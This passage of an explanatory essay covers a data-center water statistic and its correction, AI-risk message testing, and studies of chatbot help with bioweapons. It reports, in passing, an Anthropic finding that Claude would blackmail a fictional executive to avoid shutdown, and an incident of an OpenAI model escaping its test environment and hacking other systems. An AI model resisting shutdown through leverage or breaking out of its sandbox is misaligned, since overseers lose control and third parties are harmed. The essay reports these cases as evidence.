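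Companies and governments have also kept water figures secret, which gives towns little reason to believe reassuring ones. When Google planned a data center in Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to tell the researcher Daniel Pena how much water it would need, because it considered the number proprietary. Pena sued and won in March 2023. The figure was 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use, and it came out shortly before a drought left many people in Montevideo with salty tap water. Masley thinks the center would really have used about 0.3 percent of the city's supply. Google later switched to a cooling system that doesn't use water and planned a smaller building. In Oregon, the city of The Dalles fought a newspaper in court for about a year before releasing Google's figures. Some developers have asked farmers and local officials to sign nondisclosure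 agreements, which several of Masley's readers blame for much of the distrust.

Other stories about water are less accurate. Masley describes an influential headline that led readers to think a data center's cooling system had dried up its neighbors' taps, although the article was about the center's construction.

### The error in *Empire of AI*

One chapter of Hao's book, published in May 2025, follows activists who fought Google's plan to build a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, with about 88,000 residents. They read all 347 pages of Google's environmental filing and found that the center could draw 169 liters of drinking water a second. Chile was in its ninth year of drought. Hao added that the center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of Cerrillos.

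In her endnotes, Hao calculates that at 169 liters a second, the center would use about 5.33 billion liters a year. Her source had asked the local water authority for a figure in liters, and the authority reported that residents used 5,097,946 in 2019. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,045. But the authority had answered in cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each, so the correct ratio was 1.045.

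Such a number is easy to check by dividing it by the population. If 88,000 people used 5.1 million liters in a year, each would have had about 160 milliliters a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which is less than a glass. The correct units give about 160 liters a day per person.

Hao had suspected this mistake. She replied under Masley's post that the numbers had seemed strange, and that a Chilean journalist working with her had asked the authority whether it had mixed up its units. The authority never answered. Other journalists and local groups confirmed the number, perhaps because they were relying on the same figure, so Hao kept it. Her four fact-checkers and the book's many reviewers didn't catch the mistake.

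Masley challenged the number in November 2025. Hao first told him that most of his criticisms came from "philosophical differences", but she had her colleague ask the authority again. On 17 December, Hao (2025) published a correction. She thanked Masley, showed the faulty document, wrote "I take full responsibility" and promised steps to prevent a repeat. In the corrected text, she writes that the center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

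She also corrected a second passage, which said AI could "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year. The figure came from the Riverside study's projection of how much water would be withdrawn. Masley had pointed out that, under the study's projection, power plants would return most of this water to its source, and that only about 3 percent of it would be drinking water.

Masley and Hao still disagree about Cerrillos. Masley notes that 169 liters a second was the most the center could draw, not its expected average. If it had used a fifth of its maximum, as Google did in The Dalles, it would have needed about 21 percent as much water as the residents. Hao replies that any lower figure would be speculation because nobody had built the center, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48 percent more at three data centers in Spain.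 Hao's "could use" is accurate for a maximum, but a reader will probably take a yearly total as a forecast. Many people similarly mistook RCP8.5, a high-end climate scenario, for the likely one.

The activists in Cerrillos campaigned on a number from Google's own filing, 169 liters a second, and didn't need the false comparison. In 2024, after a Chilean court ordered a new review of the permit, Google said it would start the application over and use air cooling instead.

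### How critics and defenders reacted

Masley added a note to his post praising Hao for being direct and saying the revised chapter gave readers a better understanding. But his post had an arithmetic error of its own. Microsoft's data centers in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there, and he compared this to the water used by 14 acres of corn. He had used the volume of a full inch of water on an acre where he meant a tenth of an inch. The correct figure is about 140 acres, or 40 percent of an average Iowa corn farm instead of 4 percent. That still supports his argument that the amount is modest by the standards of farming, but the mistake shows that people who check others' numbers can also be wrong by a factor of ten.

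Some of Hao's admirers accepted the correction and kept their opinion of the AI industry. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* praises Hao for holding AI companies to account, but says that wasting water isn't one of the things they have done wrong. One commenter on Masley's post was harsher, accusing Hao of believing any claim that makes AI look bad. In April 2026, the Engineering Ethics Blog noted that Hao's book topped an Amazon bestseller list and had won a National Book Critics Circle Award, but complained that it still contained numerous errors. The blogger kept cycling past signs in San Marcos, Texas, that said "No Data Centers" above a faucet with a single drop of water.

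In her correction, Hao explained the mistake and promised to do better, much like the response that earned scientists the most trust in the experiments on self-correction. The award and the sales suggest that the correction didn't ruin her reputation, though they don't show how many readers heard about it.

Conservative opponents used the error to dismiss concern about water use in general. In May 2026, the conservative website Townhall reproduced a social media post which said that the "hysteria around water was built on a bogus stat" about Chile. This is also false, because reporters had written about data centers' water use in Oregon and Iowa years before the book, and the claim about a bottle of water per prompt was already popular.

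### The coalition against data centers

Most of the opposition is local. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than a hundred of them spoke against a billion-dollar data center, and the meeting lasted past 2 a.m. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that almost two thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township paused data center development for six months, and the developer withdrew. Press accounts of local opposition cited water more often than any other reason, according to an analysis by Heatmap, a climate news site.

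Environmental groups also joined for other reasons. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought air pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the national campaign to that fight and sees it as part of a longer struggle over who has to live beside polluting industries. Unions worry about jobs but have concentrated on contracts with employers.

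On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to unite these groups by announcing the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require the government to review AI products for safety before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and prevent new data centers from raising utility bills or harming the environment. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws.

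The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) doesn't rely on the water claim. Its findings mostly quote warnings about lost jobs and human extinction, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The only finding about data centers' use of resources concerns electricity. The bill lists water among the things the Secretary of Energy would have to report every quarter.

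The bill had almost no chance of passing that Congress, and the coalition behind it is uneasy. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating" to some people on the labor left, who think companies exaggerate what AI can do. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, went to a protest in Britain that the campaign group Pause AI had organized with a left-wing group. He thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb".

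### What AI risk groups said about water

The main public appeals from people worried about advanced AI don't mention water. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and cited propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. A statement in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. On 21 March 2026, about 200 people demonstrated outside the offices of AI companies in San Francisco, in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. In the speeches it quotes, David Krueger, a professor who helped organize the protest, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about human survival.

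These examples fit Masley's impression that no AI safety group promotes the false statistics. He also says that most of the groups he knows will explain the problem with the water claim if asked, and that nobody senior has asked him to keep quiet about it. But he belongs to this community and thinks well of it, and a few prominent statements don't rule out careless posts by volunteers or local chapters. The groups seem mostly to have avoided the claim in public, while a few individuals, especially Masley, corrected it.

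### Polls and ballots after the correction

The opposition to data centers grew in 2026, when any serious damage from Hao's error should have begun to appear. In 2025, developers canceled more than 25 projects worth over $50 billion after local opposition, by Heatmap's count. The total for 2026 had reached at least $260 billion by October, according to Resilience's *Communities are winning the fight against AI data centers* (2026). In an NBC News poll from around September, nearly 70 percent of respondents did not support building AI data centers. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose one in their area, while 53 percent would oppose a nuclear power plant, as reported in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*.

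The opposition also crosses party lines. The climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz told Spotlight PA (2026) that he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans so close to liberal Democrats on a chart. Living near a data center makes little difference to people's opinions, according to a Pew survey cited in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Many opponents must have formed their views from news and conversation, so accurate reporting matters more.

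On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters sided against data centers overall, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio backed measures in ten Ohio cities and villages and won all ten, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

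Candidates who wanted to pause construction also did well. Georgia and Maine elected governors who had called for a pause, while political groups funded by the AI industry spent millions of dollars with little effect. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and Democrats did well nearly everywhere that day. The local measures are better evidence of what voters thought of data centers, though most were probably in places where opponents were already organized.

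So the error didn't prevent the movement from winning, but the movement might have won by more without it. Most voters had probably never heard of Cerrillos, and none of these polls compared people who knew about the correction with people who didn't.

Opponents of data centers also had reasons to object besides water. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI, but not water. An organizer in Florida told Mahoney that people he met on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. The complaint about electricity has a stronger basis than the one about water, because data centers use a lot of power and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new equipment on to all their customers. Even so, Masley mentions in the podcast that a Lawrence Berkeley National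 Laboratory study found residential electricity prices had risen least in the states with the most new data centers. A statewide average can hide an increase in one town, but campaigners who blame every higher bill on data centers could be making another weak argument.

### Would people change their minds about water?

Researchers disagree about how much the opposition depends on the water claim. Shah thinks arguments about water often stand in for larger worries about inequality, health and who decides a community's future. If so, using less water wouldn't reduce the opposition much. Masley takes people's complaints more literally and thinks most communities would accept data centers if they knew the real drawbacks and benefits.

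A poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, gave Masley weaker support than it first seemed to. In May 2026, the center told people that data centers can recycle water and asked whether this changed their view. Thirty-seven percent said it made them more supportive, and 6 percent said less. The center called this a net shift of 31 points, and Masley cited the result. A reader pointed out that support hadn't necessarily risen by 31 points, since someone could become slightly more supportive and still be opposed. Masley agreed to edit his post. Other favorable messages got similar results, including the odd claim that AI can fight inflation, so some people may have been agreeing with whatever the pollster told them.

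The election fits Shah's view a little better, since the movement kept winning after its most famous water statistic was discredited. But Masley could answer that most voters still believed that statistic or others like it, and the faucets on the signs in San Marcos are some evidence for this.

### Warnings from inside the movement

Some opponents of data centers worry about false information. Two weeks before the election, Mohamed Suliman, writing for Resilience, a website run by an environmental nonprofit, told organizers they must share credible information to keep up their resistance. He was mostly concerned about foreign influence. OpenAI had reported that accounts from China used its model to write posts about data centers, and the security company Alethea had found Russia and Iran spreading misinformation on the subject. Suliman also listed "heavy water consumption" among the concerns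 that communities were raising.

His worry was reasonable, because the industry had already tried to discredit the movement by alleging foreign interference. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that AI industry groups had accused China-linked accounts in June of stirring up the opposition. Such accounts may well have existed, but they can't explain why hundreds of people in a Michigan township stayed at a planning meeting until two in the morning. The accusation doesn't seem to have hurt the movement much.

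People could blame AI risk groups for claims the groups didn't make, but only if they connect the groups with the campaign against data centers, and so far few seem to. When Heatmap asked opponents of data centers to explain their reasons in their own words, very few gave one related to AI safety, according to Masley. Politicians and journalists are more likely to make the connection, because they have seen Sanders include both extinction and electricity bills in the same piece of legislation.

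## Choosing AI arguments by how well they test

In March 2026, the British research group Social Change Lab ran a trial to find out which AI harms make people most willing to act. Environmental harm came first and human extinction came last. An AI risk group could respond by talking about data centers, even if it cares mainly about extinction. The group could do this without saying anything false, but people might trust it less if they learned how it had picked the argument.

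When a group stresses a harm, listeners usually assume that the group considers it serious. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a harm is serious, and that a sincere group would lead with it 80 percent of the time if it were serious and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing a sincere group lead with it should raise the listener's estimate to 80 percent. But a group that leads with whatever does best in surveys would have chosen the same harm either way, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent. That group's facts may still be true, but the listener can't infer how serious the harm is from the group's choice to stress it.

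### Which messages did best

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, to find out which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which here mostly means human extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

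Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also did well, regardless of wording. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how many people each would persuade. Someone who found all four messages persuasive still had to call one the least compelling. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone acted afterward. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

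Social Change Lab's trial came closer to measuring behavior. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. In its earlier funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the lab had planned to measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

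A score of 100 seems to mark the best performer, the environment, with the other harms scored relative to it. It can't mean that everyone who read about the environment was ready to act, because just over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Such an index can make small differences look large. If 30 percent of people were willing to act on the best message and 24 percent on the worst, a scale set by those two figures would still score the best at 100 and the worst at 0. The score of 14 shows that extinction did worse than the other harms, but not how many fewer people were willing to act on it.

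The two tests gave similar results for extinction but differed on which message worked best. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but only moderately well in Britain. The American test included no messages about the environment, so it couldn't have shown that messages about environmental harm were more effective. A campaigner who always followed the latest test would have switched from jobs to the environment within half a year.

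Message testing can also help campaigners find better support for a claim they already make. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives used dials to show how they felt about a script as they listened. The script moved from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risks. In the first round, the script supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

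For the second round, the script instead described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. It had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. Still, the more persuasive argument was also the stronger one in this case, because an actual incident is better evidence than a chief executive's opinion.

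The extinction argument might test better today than it did in the two surveys. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in a post about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed the warning and put the odds at more than 10 percent within a decade. But reading an alarming post takes less effort than joining a campaign, and nobody seems to have repeated either survey since.

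### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Some critics want campaigners to say less about extinction because they think it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether it does in three 2024 experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk. Others read headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

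In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The third experiment confirmed the effect on catastrophe ratings, but the effect on ratings of immediate harms was smaller and could have been due to chance.

One result fit the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Overall, the headlines don't seem to have distracted people from immediate harms, which participants in every group still thought were more likely than existential ones.

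Experiments with a few headlines can't show what years of coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that talk of extinction could still influence which problems governments and funders work on, even if it doesn't distract individual readers. But the experiments suggest that AI risk groups can talk about extinction without making the public care less about jobs or bias.

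### The case for leading with nearer harms

People who recommend starting with nearer harms point out that these harms are real. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. A campaigner who raises these subjects is addressing concerns the audience already has.

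Supporters also argue that people act when a problem affects them. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement, and in its later trial anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The campaign group Pause AI drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in Pennsylvania, and the project was canceled. Signing a petition is easier than marching, but local opponents of data centers have also filled meeting halls.

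Concern about one harm may also lead to laws that cover others. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* argues that the climate movement made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which regulates far more than that kind of post. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might settle for a shallow measure such as age limits for chatbots.

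Engagious's first round gives this argument mixed support. Although participants heard about current problems first, conservatives found the catastrophic risks implausible, and their concern didn't widen until they heard about a real incident. But participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign might therefore win rules that reduce the risk of extinction without convincing most people that the risk exists.

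### Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and runs a fund that starts AI companies, thinks this approach is dishonest. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects the "intellectual honesty" of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example is a large study by a British group, evidently Social Change Lab. He expects a flood of messages about warfare and the environment because those subjects tested well.

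Ng calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic, but he complains that campaigners present only one side of complicated questions. He says the public thinks much worse of data centers than they deserve, and that companies that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. If he is right about the layoffs, campaigners who lead with job losses because the topic tests well could end up repeating weak arguments.

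Ng also has a political aim, as his letter supports a White House proposal to stop states from passing their own limits on AI development. To show what propaganda can do, he says oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, and that this fear held the industry back and led to millions of deaths from air pollution. But reactors were also expensive and often late, so his example gives fear too much of the blame.

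Ng credits the AI Panic blog, where Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a similar charge. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory had surveyed people to see which descriptions of the danger worked best. Republicans responded more to "dangerous AI" and Democrats to "superintelligent AI". The groups were looking for a persuasive way to express their main concern rather than replacing it with a more popular one. Weiss-Blatt is less forgiving than Ng toward sincere believers. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she criticizes a documentary for giving "baseless claims" the same standing as expert opinion.

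### How well the objection holds up

Ng is right about the purpose of some of the research. In its proposal, Social Change Lab promised to identify three to five concerns and ways of presenting them that would make people more willing to act, and to advise at least two major AI advocacy organizations. It also planned to study the anti-nuclear and anti-GM movements for lessons on mobilizing people.

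Trippenbach and colleagues give Ng even better evidence. They explain that vivid stories make people overestimate how common an event is, so a case like Adam Raine's may seem more typical than it is. They then recommend such stories to get AI onto the political agenda, "regardless of how common they may be". In effect, they advise campaigners to benefit from a mistake the audience is likely to make. They published this advice openly, but a parent who heard only the resulting campaign wouldn't know about it.

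Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, were testing a disputed claim about public opinion. They didn't tell campaigners which message to use, so Ng's description doesn't fit their work.

The known funding doesn't suggest a single organized campaign against AI. Social Change Lab listed nine recent funders, including the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. None is an AI company. But the lab gave this list while still seeking $52,750 from donors on Manifund for its message tests and related research, so someone else may have paid for the trial. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for a communications agency and a think tank. Engagious doesn't name its client, which makes it harder to judge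 why the client wanted the research.

There is little sign that AI risk groups have followed the advice to play down extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on an event in Berkeley where video creators learned how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. In November, Wiblin (2026) began *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, with the fear of an AI-driven catastrophe. He acknowledged that most people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast don't yet consider the issue extremely important. The extinction argument came last both times it was tested, so the groups that still lead with it probably don't choose their arguments by how well they test.

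*AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a movement already divided between people who work on immediate harms and people who work on extinction risk. Ng writes as if a single "anti-AI coalition" had tried the extinction argument, failed, and moved on to others. When public debate turns from extinction to data centers, the same people may have changed their argument, or different people may be getting the attention. Opposition to data centers looks mostly like the second case, since local residents started much of it.

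Supporters of AI study public opinion too. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks about AI* examines how to build public trust so that people will adopt AI faster. It used a 2025 survey of 3,727 British adults, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The Tony Blair Institute is a think tank and isn't quite an industry group, though it has received large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. AI companies and the political groups they fund very probably test their advertisements, as most large campaigns do, but they don't usually publish the results. Ng can quote Social Change Lab because it was open about its work.

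The only pro-AI script with published reactions, which Engagious tested for comparison, did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious was looking for arguments in favor of safety rules, so it may not have written the strongest case for AI.

### Choosing, overstressing and repeating

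Much of the disagreement comes from treating different practices as the same. In one, a campaigner chooses among claims they believe and consider important. Someone who fears both mass unemployment and extinction might talk to a union about jobs and to a defense committee about loss of control. Teachers and doctors also adapt what they say to their listeners, and few people call that dishonest. If the union later learned about the campaigner's fear of extinction, it would have no reason to doubt what it had heard about jobs.

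But a campaigner who stresses a claim they think is minor can mislead listeners without saying anything false. Suppose an advocate believes that data centers do little environmental damage but leads with that damage because the argument scored 100. Listeners would come away with a false idea of what worries the advocate and how serious the damage is. Ng's objection applies best to this case. A company could also answer the complaint by switching to clean power, and the advocate would then have to oppose the data center for a reason they had never mentioned.

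Advocates who repeat a claim they think is false are lying, not just choosing a message, even if the claim came from an ally. An example is saying that a chatbot uses a bottle of water per prompt, while knowing that it doesn't, because the line gets a reaction. None of the researchers who tested messages recommended this. A test of persuasiveness can't prevent it, because respondents rate how compelling a message is and usually can't tell whether it is true.

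Outsiders can't see what a campaigner believes, so they have to judge by behavior. Ng looks at whether a group's position is consistent or changes with whatever might sway the public. This is a sensible test, though it would wrongly condemn a group that changed its emphasis because of new evidence, such as a model escaping from a test environment. It also helps to look at a group's spending. People have reason to be suspicious of a group that talks mainly about the environment but funds only research on loss of control.

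Nobody has measured how much trust a group loses when people learn that it chose its arguments this way. The message tests measured which arguments persuaded people, but not how they would feel about a group that used the results. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same accurate message about jobs, telling a random half that the group picked it after a survey, and comparing how much each half trusts the group's next warning. So far, the evidence that groups lose trust this way is mostly that their opponents expect it. Ng evidently expected his readers to disapprove of the surveys, since he gave them more attention than any factual error.

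## Early evidence on AI bioweapons help and AI blackmail

AI risk groups found it harder to disown weak arguments from their own side than the false claims about water, which other people had made. In 2023, researchers warned that chatbots could help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Critics thought the evidence was too weak to support the conclusions people drew from it. Both warnings have since gained some support, but not all of the original claims have.

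### A classroom exercise and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how someone might try to get them. The researchers concluded that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". At the end of the paper, they called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

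Some of the same researchers then studied open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and alter it. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, which cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. For about $200, other people had made a version that rarely refused a request. Seventeen volunteers posed as terrorists and spent one to three hours asking the original and the altered version how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. The virus probably wouldn't spread today because most people have some immunity.

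The altered model nearly always tried to answer requests that the original nearly always refused. No volunteer obtained all the necessary information, though one came close. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would let more people acquire biological weapons, however well the developer had safeguarded the models. They proposed making developers legally liable for any resulting disaster.

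The hackathon's comparison of the two versions showed that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. But neither the hackathon nor the classroom exercise had a group that used only the internet. Suppose that 80 percent of people with a chatbot find a certain fact, and 75 percent of people with a search engine do. The chatbot adds five percentage points, but a study without the second group would measure only the 80 percent. Gopal and colleagues had compiled a checklist of the necessary information from websites and scientific papers, so they knew that at least an expert could find it without a chatbot.

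### How policy papers used the evidence

The blogger 1a3orn criticized both studies in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. The blogger traced every citation about biological weapons in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that wanted developers to keep some future models closed. Several led back to the classroom exercise. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, had also cited the exercise to support the claim that AI will increase the number of people who could commit bioterrorism.

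1a3orn argued that such papers had to establish whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped them from building a weapon. Textbooks explain how atomic bombs work, but few people can get refined uranium. 1a3orn also complained that none of the studies could have shown open models to be harmless, because none measured what people could do without the models.

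The policy paper's defenders made good points in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. One quoted a footnote from the paper in which its authors denied claiming that existing models were already too risky. Another pointed out that Gopal and colleagues had asked for liability and insurance, not a ban. 1a3orn agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the policy paper also blurred it by describing models that might be far off and then recommending action soon.

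People on the other side also made concessions. A co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of its sources valid. One of Gopal's co-authors accepted that the hackathon couldn't show that current open models made bioterrorism more likely, because it had no internet-only group, but stood by the warning about future models. Jeff Kaufman worked with some of the researchers at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics. In *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that he liked much of the hackathon paper but thought its main point wasn't settled.

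Researchers in this field also have evidence that they won't publish because it might help a terrorist. A SecureBio employee made this point in a comment on the essay, but admitted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that a group asking for laws based on secret evidence should be unusually open about everything else, and should pay skeptics to examine its reasoning.

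In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to Congress that AI could fill in some of the difficult steps toward a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would fill in all of them within two or three years. Anthropic did not publish the tests behind this forecast, so outsiders had to take it on trust.

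### Studies with a comparison group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research organization RAND, compared attack planning with and without a chatbot, a comparison that had been missing. Small teams were asked to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Experts rated the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, so the study may have underestimated what a version without safeguards could do. Newspapers had treated a preliminary RAND report in October 2023 as evidence that chatbots could help plan such attacks. One effective altruist publicized the new result partly because they thought they had passed on earlier claims in a newsletter.

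On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about making biological threats. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

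Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a dispute over that last result. Critics objected that OpenAI had set a stricter threshold for significance, which it did because it tested many outcomes. OpenAI's reason was sound, since testing many outcomes will turn up some effects by chance, as with Séralini's rats. But when researchers are looking for a danger, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. Walsh also thought even OpenAI's phrase "mild uplift" might be too strong, because participants only had to find information and didn't make anything.

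*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was a laboratory study of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of lab work. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

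Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

The trial had so few successes that even a doubling of the success rate would probably have gone undetected, so it doesn't show that chatbots were useless. People with chatbots did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 percent of them grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 percent of those without. Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data fit anything from 0.75 to 2.6 times as likely. The result is evidence against the claim that the chatbots of that time put pandemic viruses within reach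 of people without training. It also suggests that 1a3orn was right to ask whether information was the main obstacle.

### Newer models and the companies' judgments

Tests done on computers gave more alarming results. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a SecureBio test of practical problems in virus research, on which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists in 2025. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. In an Anthropic trial with 33 participants, biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but no plan was fully workable.

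Anthropic's own risk judgments changed over the same period. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it was adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before knowing whether the model needed them. It later adopted two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
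| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Stronger safeguards because of what the model could do |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as reaching the lower threshold but not the higher one |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | The same |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as reaching the lower threshold |

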